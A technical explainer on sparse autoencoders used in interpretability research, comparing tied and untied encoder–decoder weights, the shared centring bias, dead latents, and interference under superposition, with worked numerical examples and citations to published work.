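# Tied and untied encoder and decoder weights in sparse autoencoders

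## The two designs and the reasons first given for them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can examine one at a time. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. An SAE has an encoder, which detects certain directions in the larger network's activity, and a decoder, which adds those directions back together. The weights are tied if the decoder uses the transpose of the encoder's matrix, and untied if training learns a separate matrix for each. In autumn 2023, two teams applied SAEs to language models within weeks of each other, one using tied weights and the other untied.

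### What an SAE takes apart

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of n numbers, called its activation, which is a point in n-dimensional space. Language models are usually transformers, and researchers mostly collect activations from a transformer's residual stream (the running vector passed from layer to layer) or its MLP layers (blocks of neurons that read from that vector and write back to it).

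Single neurons make poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In a common explanation, the network uses features, which are directions in activation space that each represent one thing. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that uses more than n features must let some of them overlap. This is called superposition. Overlap does little harm while few features are active at once. When several are active, each adds a little to any measurement taken along directions that overlap with its own, and this unwanted addition is called interference.

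An SAE is meant to recover the features from the activations alone. Its hidden layer has m latents, each intended to capture one feature, and m is usually larger than n. Each latent has an encoder row, a bias and a decoder column. To compute a latent's value, the SAE takes the dot product of the activation and the encoder row, adds the bias and applies the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. To decode, it multiplies each latent's decoder column by the latent's value and sums the results.

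For example, an SAE might receive the activation x = (3, 0.5) and have three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder and decoder share these directions, which each have length 1, and each latent has a bias of −1. The dot products of x with the directions are 3, 0.5 and −2.2. Adding the biases gives 2, −0.5 and −3.2, and the ReLU leaves 2, 0 and 0. The decoder then outputs 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), which differs from x by (1, 0.5), a squared error of 1.25.

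Training adjusts the weights to lower the sum of this reconstruction error and an L1 penalty, which is the total of the latents' values multiplied by a coefficient that the designer sets. With a coefficient of 0.1, the sum in the example is 1.25 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.45. The penalty makes the autoencoder sparse because it pushes latents towards zero unless they reduce the error by more than they add to the penalty. It also shrinks the latents that stay on. For example, if a latent's correct value is 2 and the coefficient is 1, the sum of its squared error and its penalty is lowest when it outputs 1.5.

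Papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often report a few measurements. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. A dead latent never or almost never fires. Once its input to the ReLU is negative on all the data, it passes no gradient, so training cannot easily revive it. The encoder-decoder cosine compares a latent's encoder row with its decoder column and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Good reconstruction and sparsity scores do not prove that the latents match real features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar SAE quality metrics for trained transformers and transformers with random weights.

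### One matrix or two

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used the tied design:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c$$

Here x is the activation, c holds the m latent values, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The matrix M has m rows and n columns, and each row has length 1. Each latent uses one row both for detection and as the vector it adds to the output. Without the length constraint, training could lower the L1 penalty by making the rows longer and the latent values smaller, with no gain in sparsity.

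Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used the untied design:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The latent values are now written f. The encoder W_e has the same shape as M, and the decoder W_d has the shape of M's transpose. Only the decoder columns must have length 1, and the encoder rows can have any length and direction. The vector b_d is subtracted from the activations before encoding and added back after decoding. In the two-number example, an untied first latent could keep (1, 0) as its decoder column and use (1.1, −0.2) as its encoder row. Its value would rise from 2 to 2.2, and the squared error would fall from 1.25 to 0.89.

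Setting W_e = M, W_d = Mᵀ, b_e = b and b_d = 0 turns the second pair of equations into the first. An untied SAE can therefore compute anything that a tied SAE of the same size can, and its lowest attainable training loss is never higher. This does not guarantee that training will find that optimum, or that a lower loss brings the latents closer to the network's features.

The untied design has to store a second matrix. For n = 512 and m = 4,096, the size of the SAE that Bricken and colleagues analysed most closely, one matrix holds 512 × 4,096 = 2,097,152 numbers. The tied design adds 4,096 encoder biases, for a total of 2,101,248 parameters. The untied design has two matrices, 4,096 encoder biases and the 512 entries of b_d, for a total of 4,198,912. At four bytes a number, the difference is about 8 megabytes, which is negligible, but it grows with the product of n and m. Bricken and colleagues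 consider an MLP layer of width 10,000 with a hundred times as many latents, which gives roughly 20 billion parameters in two matrices of 10 billion each. Tying them would halve the total. Tying saves only storage, because both designs perform the same two matrix multiplications on every input.

### From older autoencoders to 2023

*Representation Learning* (2012), a survey, traces tied weights to the first deep networks that researchers built by stacking single-layer autoencoders, around 2007, where the purpose was to restrict the model's capacity. *Switched linear encoding with rectified linear autoencoders* (2013) describes tying as the common choice. The reasons it gives are that tying makes the same dictionary (the set of learned directions) serve for both encoding and decoding, halves the parameters, and implicitly constrains the directions towards orthonormality, meaning that they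 are perpendicular to one another and of length 1. The orthonormality argument does not fully apply to superposition. Of 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, at most 512 can all be perpendicular to one another, so some pairs must overlap however the model is trained.

The work that led to the 2023 papers began with untied weights. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from known directions and found that a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered those directions in its decoder. The encoder had a weight matrix, a bias and a ReLU, and the decoder had a separate matrix with unit-length columns and no bias. They also warned that if the L1 penalty was too weak, an autoencoder could reach a low reconstruction error and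 still recover the true directions poorly, so reconstruction error alone could not show which design was right.

Sharkey later supervised the project by Cunningham and colleagues, which introduced tied weights. Bricken and colleagues kept the untied weights of the 2022 report and added the shared bias. They present untied weights as a departure from the usual autoencoder, which is fair relative to the older literature.

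### Three reasons for tying and one against

Cunningham and colleagues explain in a footnote why they tied the encoder and decoder weights. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same as the direction that defines it, or very close to it. They also wanted to halve the memory the SAE needs and to make clear which vector to call the feature, since an untied latent has two candidates.

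The memory saving is simple arithmetic, but the expectation about directions is a hypothesis. It is exactly true if all the features are perpendicular, because the dot product with a feature's direction then returns only that feature's strength. Under superposition the features overlap, so the hypothesis needs evidence. The team's own experience was mixed, since they switched to separate matrices for MLP activations.

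Hoagy Cunningham seems to have had a further argument for tied weights. His co-author Aidan Ewart relayed it, as he understood it, in the comments on *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, an October 2023 post by another co-author, Robert Huben. The argument was that an MLP layer probably picks out a feature with a simple dot product, and a tied SAE does the same. Ewart was not convinced, and the analogy doesn't seem to favor tying, because an untied latent also reads the activation with a single dot product, using a separate encoder vector. The comparison is a reason to keep the encoder to one layer, but it doesn't determine which vector that layer should use.

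Bricken and colleagues avoided stronger dictionary learning methods partly because they worried that such methods might recover features from the activations that the language model itself cannot access. Huben approached the same issue by asking why anyone who untied the weights should use a linear encoder rather than a deeper one, but he did not claim to know the answer.

Huben's example of ablation (removing a feature to see what changes) shows a practical reason to want a single unambiguous vector for each feature. Suppose a latent has the value 5, and the researcher subtracts 5 times its direction from the activation. In a tied SAE with unit-length rows, the input to the ReLU falls by exactly 5, so the latent becomes zero. In an untied SAE, the researcher has to choose which vector to subtract. If it is the decoder column, and the encoder row also has length 1 but lies at 60 degrees to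 it, the input falls by only 2.5, leaving the latent at half its original value.

Users of untied SAEs choose a feature's direction by convention. Bricken and colleagues use the decoder column and subtract it when they ablate the feature, but the encoder can still give a nonzero reading afterward.

As a reason against tying the weights, Bricken and colleagues report that in their trained SAEs, the angles between the encoder rows of similar features are larger than those between the decoder columns, which keeps one feature from activating a similar feature's latent. They offer this as intuition and anecdotal evidence, and say they ran no rigorous ablations of their design changes.

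Comparing the two papers does not settle the matter either, because the teams also differed in nearly everything else.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder weights | tied | untied |
| Biases | encoder only | encoder, plus one vector shared by input and output |
| Main source of activations | residual stream | MLP layer |
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M (6 and 24 layers) | a one-layer transformer |
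| Activation vectors for training the SAE | 5 to 50 million | about 8 billion |
| Dead latents | no countermeasure | periodic resets during training |

Both teams found interpretable latents, so both designs can work. Huben would have liked to choose the design that scored better on interpretability, but he thought the metrics of the time were too coarse and unreliable for that.

### Other ties in the same models

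The word "tied" has other uses in work on SAEs that are easy to confuse with this one. In tied initialisation, the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, possibly rescaled, but may then drift away from it, so the SAE is still untied. Gated SAEs, a later variant, use one computation in the encoder to decide which latents are on and another to estimate how strongly. To save parameters, both computations use the same matrix, with a separate scale factor for each latent. The weights are shared only within the encoder, and the decoder has its own matrix.

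Biases can also be tied. Bricken and colleagues describe their input and output biases as tied, meaning that the SAE subtracts b_d before encoding and adds the same b_d after decoding. Their weights, however, are untied. Cunningham and colleagues use tied weights and no b_d.

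## The shared bias that centres the activations

An SAE subtracts the shared bias b_d before encoding and adds it back after decoding because activations rarely average to zero. Bricken and colleagues collected theirs from an MLP layer after its ReLU, so no coordinate was negative, and every coordinate that was ever active had a positive mean. Without b_d, an SAE has to handle this constant offset with its latents and their biases.

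### What each end of the bias adds

Multiplying out the encoder's formula gives

$$W_e(x - b_d) + b_e = W_e x + (b_e - W_e b_d)$$

The bracketed term on the right is a fixed vector with one number per latent. An encoder without the subtraction can learn this vector as part of its bias and compute the same latent values on every input. So the subtraction adds no expressive power to an encoder that already has a bias.

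For example, suppose the activations have mean 3u, where u is a unit vector. A latent whose encoder row w has w·u = 0.2 then receives a constant input of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Setting b_d = 3u removes this constant, and so does lowering the latent's encoder bias by 0.6.

The decoder has no second bias that could replace b_d in this way. Without b_d, the reconstruction is zero whenever all the latents are off, so some latents must stay on to reproduce the mean. A latent that points along u would have to output about 3 on every input. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1, that adds about 0.3 to the training loss for each input. It also raises L0 by one, and a researcher can learn very little about any particular text from a latent that is always on. A decoder bias of 3u supplies the same vector without adding to the penalty, which applies only to latent values.

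### Why a redundant subtraction can change training

Two SAEs that can compute the same functions may still learn differently, partly because their latents start with different offsets. If all the biases begin at zero, the latent with w·u = 0.2 starts with a constant input of 0.6, and a latent with w·u = −0.2 starts with −0.6. The second latent is dead from the start if the varying part of its input never exceeds 0.6. Starting b_d at 3u removes both offsets. Encoder biases could do this too, but the designer would have to calculate a separate starting value for each latent.

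The other reason is the gradient. Let r = x̂ − x be the reconstruction error, λ the L1 coefficient, and D a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each latent that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The loss on one input is ‖r‖² plus λ times the sum of the latent values. The shared vector affects this loss directly at the output and indirectly through the latents, and the chain rule gives one term for each route:

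$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_d} = 2r \; - \; W_e^{T} D\,(2W_d^{T} r + \lambda \mathbf{1})$$

Here **1** is a vector of ones. The output term, 2r, is the gradient an ordinary decoder bias would receive. The input term, everything after the minus sign, arises because raising b_d changes the latents' inputs, and therefore both the error and the penalty. The expression D(2W_dᵀr + λ**1**) is also the gradient for the encoder bias b_e.

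This matters most for dead latents, which always have a 0 in D, so their encoder rows and biases get no gradient. The shared vector still gets the output term of its gradient, and any change to it shifts the input of every latent, including the dead ones.

Suppose every latent is off and b_d is zero. The average error is then −3u, so the average output term is −6u. A plain gradient step with learning rate 0.01 moves b_d to 0.06u, which raises the constant input of the latent with w·u = −0.2 from −0.6 to −0.588. Without the subtraction, the decoder bias would move by the same amount, but the latent's constant input would stay at −0.6.

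### Anthropic's toy tests and the geometric median

Bricken and colleagues added the shared bias after testing their autoencoder on toy problems whose data had an offset. The autoencoder failed to reproduce the "bounce plots" from their earlier toy work until they added a learned bias at both the encoder input and the decoder output. They list their changes to the standard autoencoder in rough order of importance, and the shared bias comes first, ahead of untying the weights.

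The test introduced the subtraction before the encoder and the decoder bias at the same time, so it can't show that the subtraction was needed. Given the algebra above, a decoder bias alone might have been enough.

They credit observations by Marius Hobbhahn as their motivation, probably those in *more findings on memorization and double descent*, a post about small networks that memorise their training data. One experiment used a two-layer network with separate weight matrices, a ReLU between the layers and a bias on each layer. The network had to reproduce inputs with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The bias before the ReLU lifted the activations to just above zero, which kept the ReLU from erasing them. The role of the output bias was less clear, and its values seemed to depend largely on the initial weights. Because this network subtracts nothing from its input, the post gives a reason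 to take biases seriously but little reason to use the same vector at the input and the output.

Bricken and colleagues started b_d at the geometric median of the data, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations:

$$b_d = \arg\min_b \sum_i \lVert x_i - b \rVert$$

The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so a few remote points can pull it a long way. On a line, the geometric median is the ordinary median. For the values 2, 3, 3, 4 and 103, the median is 3 and the mean is 23.

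Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the mean and the geometric median of the activations agreed closely in 15 of the 19 models they examined, so the choice between them often makes little difference. In the other four, a small fraction of tokens had extremely large activations. In one of these, the language model ModernBERT, 55.1% of the latents in an untrained SAE at layer 16 were dead without centring. Centring on the mean raised this to 89.0%, and centring on the geometric median lowered it to zero.

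### Freezing, learning and presetting the bias

Simon and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on what the shared bias does in training. They wanted to know why the same SAE recipe leaves almost no dead latents on some models and a large majority on others. If μ is the mean activation, a latent's input before any bias is

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The constant part, w·μ, is the 0.6 in the earlier example. Simon and colleagues measure its relative size with the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. When the encoder rows are random unit vectors in n dimensions, the constant part differs from latent to latent with a standard deviation of about ‖μ‖/√n. The varying part differs from input to input with a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√n. Over 100,000 inputs, the largest value of the varying part is about 4.26 of its standard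 deviations, if it follows a normal distribution. A latent whose constant part lies further below zero than that never fires. The expected share of such latents is

$$\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This comes to about 1 in 100,000 when γ is 1, 20% when γ is 5 and 42% when γ is 20, and it approaches one half as γ grows. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genomic models, the rank correlation between γ and the measured share was 0.82. The formula predicts too many dead latents where activations have heavy tails, because an occasional extreme input switches on a latent that it counts as dead.

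To study recovery, Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 100 known directions in 50 dimensions, plus a constant offset. They used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latent values on each input and need no L1 penalty. At γ = 20, latents whose inputs were always negative stayed dead for the whole run if the shared bias was frozen. If the bias could learn, the number of these latents fell slowly, but some remained after 2 million steps. This is evidence about the effect of subtracting the bias specifically, since a bias added only at the output can't change a dead latent's input.

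Recovery was slow because b_d was slow to learn the mean. It covered about 99% of the mean within roughly 200,000 steps when γ was 5 or less, but only 50 to 70% after 2 million steps when γ was 30 or more. Simon and colleagues give two causes. The gradient for an encoder weight grows with the size of the input, while the gradient for a bias does not, so the live latents learn to reproduce the mean first. Once they have, little error is left to drive the output term. At γ = 20, b_d reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps with all the weights frozen, but only 87% after a million steps of normal training.

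An L1 penalty should weaken that competition, because it shrinks the latents' values and so keeps them from fully reproducing the mean. The remaining error keeps pushing b_d towards the mean, which doesn't happen in TopK SAEs. The recovery times may therefore be longer than those of the L1-trained SAEs of 2023.

Starting b_d at the centre of the data avoids the wait. On one layer of ESM3, a protein model, it cut the share of dead latents at the start of training from 83% to almost zero. Simon and colleagues then checked trained SAEs with 8,192 latents against 187 known biological concepts. The centred SAE had individual latents that reliably detected 127 of the concepts, compared with 73 for the uncentred SAE. On GPT-2 and Pythia, two language models with low γ, centring made little difference to the number of dead latents.

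### What later recipes kept

Later recipes have generally kept the decoder bias but differ over the subtraction. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, kept both ends and called the vector b_pre. Their TopK encoder, however, has no b_e:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}))$$

The redundancy argument fails here because the encoder has no separate bias to absorb W_enc b_pre, so removing the subtraction would leave it with no bias. The bias that the subtraction provides is more restricted than b_e, since b_pre has one adjustable number for each coordinate of the activation, while b_e would have one for each latent.

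Gao and colleagues also subtract from each activation the average of its own coordinates before the SAE receives it. This differs from centring because it doesn't remove the mean over the data. For example, the activations (4, 2) and (5, 1) become (1, −1) and (2, −2), which still average to (1.5, −1.5). According to Simon and colleagues, Gao and colleagues justified centring only by saying that it "helps training", and did not ablate it. Gated SAEs, also from 2024, use the decoder bias as the centring term of the reconstruction.

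Anthropic later moved away from its 2023 method. According to Simon and colleagues, the version it published in April 2024 no longer started the bias at the centre of the data. In the January 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues described an encoder that computes W_e x + b_e without first subtracting a bias from x, and a decoder bias that starts at zero.

The 2025 recipe has other ways of preventing dead latents. It uses a sample of the data to set the initial b_e so that every latent fires on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs, which is 1% for an SAE with a million latents. A latent with a constant input of −0.6 therefore gets a higher bias to compensate. The recipe also adds a small penalty on latents that fail to fire, which gives dead latents a gradient. Conerly and colleagues believe that the initial values of b_e are important for avoiding dead latents, but they say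 they have not extensively ablated their choices. Their equations also allow the target output to differ from the input, even in its number of dimensions, and a single shared vector would not suit both the input and the output of such a model.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a paper on SAEs for specific subject domains, also omits the subtraction and keeps the decoder bias. At least one training library still supports the older form. The AI Safety Foundation's *Tied Biases (Pre-Encoder and Post-Decoder)*, an undated documentation page, describes a component that applies the shared bias before the encoder and after the decoder. The page refers users to the appendix by Bricken and colleagues. The surrounding code sets the bias's starting value.

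### Separating the bias from the weights

Nothing in the equations connects b_d to the choice between tied and untied weights. A tied SAE can have a shared bias too:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(M(x - b_d) + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c + b_d$$

The shared bias adds only n parameters to the design of Cunningham and colleagues, whose only bias was in the encoder. Conjecture's 2022 report used untied weights and no decoder bias. If an SAE built to the Anthropic recipe outperforms one built to the recipe of Cunningham and colleagues, the cause might be the separate encoder, the shared bias, or both. A comparison of tied and untied weights should therefore give both SAEs the same biases with the same starting values.

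Leaving out the decoder bias may also hurt a tied SAE more than an untied one. An untied SAE can use one latent in place of the missing bias. For example, a latent with an encoder row of zeros, an encoder bias of 3 and decoder column u adds exactly 3u to every reconstruction. A tied latent can't do this because its encoder row must also be u, so its value changes with the activation's component along u.

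How much this affected Cunningham and colleagues is uncertain. One of their two models was Pythia-410M, and Simon and colleagues found that centring made little difference to the number of dead latents at that model's middle layer. But Simon and colleagues' main experiments used TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty on latents that stay on to reproduce the mean.

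## Theory: how a separate encoder can cancel interference

Suppose a network has two features with unit directions d₁ and d₂ whose cosine is 0.6. A tied SAE with one latent per feature and no shared bias uses d₁ and d₂ as both its encoder and decoder directions. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activation is x = d₁. Its dot products with d₁ and d₂ are 1 and 0.6, and the 0.6 is interference. Without an encoder bias, the second latent fires although its feature is absent, and the decoder adds 0.6 d₂ to the reconstruction, giving a squared error of 0.36.

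An encoder bias of −0.6 reduces the false latent to 0 but also lowers the true one from 1 to 0.4. The reconstruction is then 0.4 d₁, and the squared error is 0.36 again. If both features are active, however, x = d₁ + d₂ and both dot products are 1.6. The same bias lowers them to the correct value of 1.

| Encoder bias | Latent values for x = d₁ | Squared error | Latent values for x = d₁ + d₂ | Squared error |
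|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 1.152 |
| −0.3 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.072 | 1.3 and 1.3 | 0.288 |
| −0.6 | 0.4 and 0 | 0.36 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

A bias of −0.3 gives a much smaller error on d₁, but the false latent still fires. No single bias reconstructs both inputs exactly. The bias also does not scale with the input. If the first feature has strength 2, the interference is 1.2, and a bias of −0.6 removes only half of it.

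### Subtracting the rival feature

An untied SAE can keep d₁ and d₂ as decoder columns and use different encoder rows:

$$e_1 = \frac{d_1 - 0.6\,d_2}{0.64}, \qquad e_2 = \frac{d_2 - 0.6\,d_1}{0.64}$$

The first row gives e₁·d₁ = (1 − 0.36)/0.64 = 1 and e₁·d₂ = (0.6 − 0.6)/0.64 = 0. Similarly, the second row gives e₂·d₁ = 0 and e₂·d₂ = 1. The latent values are therefore 1 and 0 for d₁, 0 and 1 for d₂, and 1 and 1 for d₁ + d₂. All three reconstructions are exact without any bias, and they remain exact at other strengths.

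For two unit directions with cosine ρ, the first row, its length and its cosine with d₁ are

$$e_1 = \frac{d_1 - \rho\,d_2}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \lVert e_1\rVert = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}, \qquad \cos(e_1, d_1) = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

In the example, the length is 1.25 and the cosine is 0.8. The drawback of the extra length is that it amplifies noise. If the activation contains random noise of standard deviation σ in every direction, the noise has standard deviation σ in the tied row's output and 1.25σ in the longer row's.

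| Cosine between d₁ and d₂ | Squared error of the tied SAE on d₁, no bias | Length of e₁ | Cosine between e₁ and d₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.005 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.29 | 0.44 |

A separate encoder barely helps when two features are nearly perpendicular and helps a lot when they are very similar, but in the second case it also amplifies noise much more. Full cancellation is therefore not the best choice when there is noise. Suppose the two features' strengths vary independently around zero with variance 1, and the noise has variance s in every direction. The linear readout with the smallest expected squared error then points along d₁ − (ρ/(1 + s)) d₂. For ρ = 0.6 and s = 1, it subtracts half as much of d₂ as full cancellation does, and its cosine with d₁ is 0.96 instead of 0.8.

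Full cancellation also makes the angle between the encoder rows wider than the angle between the decoder columns. The cosine between e₁ and e₂ is −ρ, so two decoder columns at 53 degrees have encoder rows at 127 degrees. Bricken and colleagues also reported wider encoder angles, but in their example of three latents for different kinds of base64 strings (binary data written as text), the encoder rows were still similar. That looks like partial cancellation, which noise and competition from other features should produce.

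Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who commented on their paper, explained that the encoder and decoder differ because they have different jobs. The encoder has to detect a feature with as little interference as possible, while the decoder has to match the feature's true direction regardless of interference. He also pointed to the moderate cosine similarities between encoder and decoder vectors in his own replication. In the example, e₁ is the best vector for detecting the feature and d₁ is the best for matching its direction, and they differ whenever ρ is not zero.

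### More latents than dimensions

With n features in n dimensions, a separate encoder can cancel all interference if the feature directions are linearly independent, because W_e can be the inverse of W_d. More generally, with m features, the entry in row i and column j of W_eW_d is the value the encoder gives latent i when only feature j is active, at strength 1. Cancelling all interference therefore requires W_eW_d to be the m-by-m identity matrix, which has rank m. But W_e has only n columns, so the product has rank at most n. If m is larger than n, no choice of W_e can cancel all interference.

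A third feature in the same plane shows the trade-off. Let d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0, −1), so e₁ = (1, −0.75). The tied row d₁ has a dot product of 0.6 with d₂ and 0 with d₃, while e₁ has a dot product of 0 with d₂ and 0.75 with d₃. Any row whose dot product with d₁ is 1 has the form (1, −t), and its dot products with d₂ and d₃ are 0.6 − 0.8t and t. Both equal 1/3 when t = 1/3. The best t for training depends on how often the second and third features are active and how strong they are.

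*Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026), a mathematical text on reconstructing signals from indirect measurements, defines a number for the best possible worst case. The generalised mutual coherence of a dictionary is

$$\mu(W_d) = \min_{W_e:\; e_i\cdot d_i = 1}\; \max_{i\neq j}\, |e_i\cdot d_j|$$

The minimum always exists, and a linear program can find it. The tied encoder, which is the transpose of W_d, is one of the encoders in the comparison because each unit direction has a dot product of 1 with itself. The best separate encoder therefore never has more worst-case interference than the tied one. With only d₁ and d₂, the best separate encoder has no interference, while the tied encoder has 0.6.

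Average interference has a floor too. If every latent reads its own feature at exactly 1, the diagonal entries of W_eW_d sum to m. A matrix with that trace and rank at most n has squared entries that sum to at least m²/n. Subtracting the diagonal and averaging over the remaining entries gives

$$\text{mean squared interference} \;\geq\; \frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}$$

For 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, this minimum is 0.0017, or a typical overlap of 0.041. It is the same for tied and untied encoders, and a tied encoder reaches it if the directions are spread evenly enough through the space. Untying lowers the average only where directions crowd together. Bricken and colleagues concluded that related features do cluster this way, although they had earlier pictured features repelling each other into roughly even spacing.

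Sparsity and the ReLU must reduce the remaining interference. Suppose 20 other features are active at strength 1, each with an overlap of 0.041 and a random sign. Their contributions partly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.041 × √20 = 0.18. An encoder bias of −0.4 would stop most false latents from firing while leaving the true ones on. If all 4,095 other features were active, the total would typically be about 2.6, which is larger than the signal.

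### Three directions where tying costs nothing, until two are active

The ReLU removes negative interference without a bias. Three unit directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane have pairwise dot products of −0.5. If x = d₁, the tied encoder's dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU leaves 1, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is exact for any single feature at any positive strength. The average interference before the ReLU has magnitude 0.5, which is already the minimum for three directions in two dimensions, so a separate encoder could not lower it.

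An even simpler case stores two features in one dimension, one on the positive side and the other on the negative side. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a ReLU readout recovers both features almost perfectly when they are sparse, with R² (the share of variance explained) approaching 1. The best linear readout reaches an R² of only 1/2.

In the three-direction case, the SAE no longer reconstructs the input correctly when two features are active. If x = d₁ + d₂, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, because the negative interference that kept false latents off now also weakens the true ones. The SAE outputs 0.5 d₁ + 0.5 d₂, half of the correct reconstruction, with a squared error of 0.25.

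Untying the weights doesn't remove the interference here, because the three directions sum to zero. If an encoder row has a dot product of 1 with d₁, its dot products with d₂ and d₃ must add up to −1. If its dot product with d₂ is 0, then its dot product with d₃ is −1. The row then gives the correct value of 1 for d₁ + d₂, but 0 for d₁ + d₃, where the latent should also be on. The tied row splits the −1 evenly between d₂ and d₃, so it gives 0.5 for both inputs.

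How far this case applies to language models depends on whether their features tend to have negative overlaps. The idea of negative overlaps comes from toy models of superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes the original toy model as reading its features back with the transpose of the matrix that stored them, followed by a bias and a ReLU. Because of these tied weights, the network benefits from placing its features at obtuse angles. A language model does not have to use tied weights, and the clumping that Bricken and colleagues report means that many related features overlap positively.

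### The encoder as one step of sparse coding

If the decoder is known, the ideal latent values for an input are those that give the best balance of reconstruction and sparsity for that input. Finding them is called sparse coding, and it normally takes many steps. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, start from a standard method, the iterative shrinkage thresholding algorithm (ISTA). For latent values that cannot be negative, each step is

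$$f^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(f^{(k)} + \tfrac{1}{L} W_d^{T}\big(x - W_d f^{(k)}\big) - \tfrac{\lambda}{L}\right)$$

Here f⁽ᵏ⁾ is the vector of latent values after k steps, λ is the strength of the sparsity penalty, and L is the largest eigenvalue of W_dᵀW_d. If f⁽⁰⁾ = 0, the first step gives ReLU(W_dᵀx/L − λ/L), which is a tied encoder scaled by 1/L with the same negative bias on every latent.

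Each later step subtracts the part of the input that the current latent values already account for. In the two-direction example, L is 1.6. If x = d₁ and λ is negligible, the two latent values are 0.625 and 0.375 after the first step, about 0.72 and 0.28 after the second, and about 0.97 and 0.03 after the tenth. The false latent fades because d₁ accounts for a growing share of the input. The encoder rows e₁ and e₂ produce 1 and 0 in one step because their weights already include the required subtraction.

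Learned ISTA (LISTA) builds this shortcut into a neural network. It runs a few ISTA steps as layers and learns their matrices from examples. The first layer multiplies the input x by a learned matrix W₁ and thresholds the result, and W₁ need not be the transpose of the dictionary. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which networks of 10 to 20 layers matched ISTA's accuracy in 10 to 100 times fewer iterations. They also prove that, for sufficiently sparse signals without noise, suitable weights make the error shrink exponentially with the number of layers.

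Bricken and colleagues also describe their untied encoder as an amortised linear approximation to a multi-step sparse coding algorithm, meaning that one learned function handles every input instead of a separate optimisation for each. The comparison with LISTA gives only limited support for separate weights, because LISTA is trained on examples with known latent values, which are unavailable when training an SAE, and its guarantees concern many layers.

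*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that, whatever its weights, an encoder with one linear layer and a fixed nonlinearity cannot recover the correct latent values for all inputs with up to K active features, where K is at least 2. The proof assumes that there are more features than dimensions and that the input contains enough information to identify the active features. The encoder fails because its m values before the nonlinearity lie in a space of only n dimensions, which is the rank limit again. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) likewise treats an SAE as a fast but restricted form of sparse coding, which can fail to find a better sparse code even when one exists.

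O'Neill and colleagues measured the shortfall on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time. They fixed the decoder at the true directions and trained only the encoder, so it could differ from the decoder's transpose. An encoder with a hidden layer still matched the true latent values better than one without, with a correlation nearly 10% higher. In a related test that trained encoders directly on the true values, the gap was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. The lack of a hidden layer therefore still limits the encoder substantially after untying.

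### What theorems guarantee for tied autoencoders

A tied ReLU encoder can find the active features when feature directions are nearly perpendicular. Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Sparse coding and autoencoders* for activations built from at most k features with positive strengths. They assume that the encoder rows are already close to the true directions and that overlaps are small. The proof splits each latent's input into its own feature's contribution and the interference, then bounds the interference by k times the largest overlap, plus a term for errors in the rows. With a suitable negative bias, exactly the right latents turn on with high probability.

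The condition is strict. If the rows are exactly right and all strengths are 1, the proof requires the largest overlap to be at most 1/(3k), where k is the number of active features. For two active features the limit is about 0.17, so the pair with cosine 0.6 is far outside the guarantee. Since 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions have a typical overlap of at least 0.041, the condition can hold for at most 8 active features. Recovery may still succeed when the condition fails, because the proof assumes the worst case, where all the interference adds up. The guarantee also covers only which latents are on, and the bias still shrinks their values.

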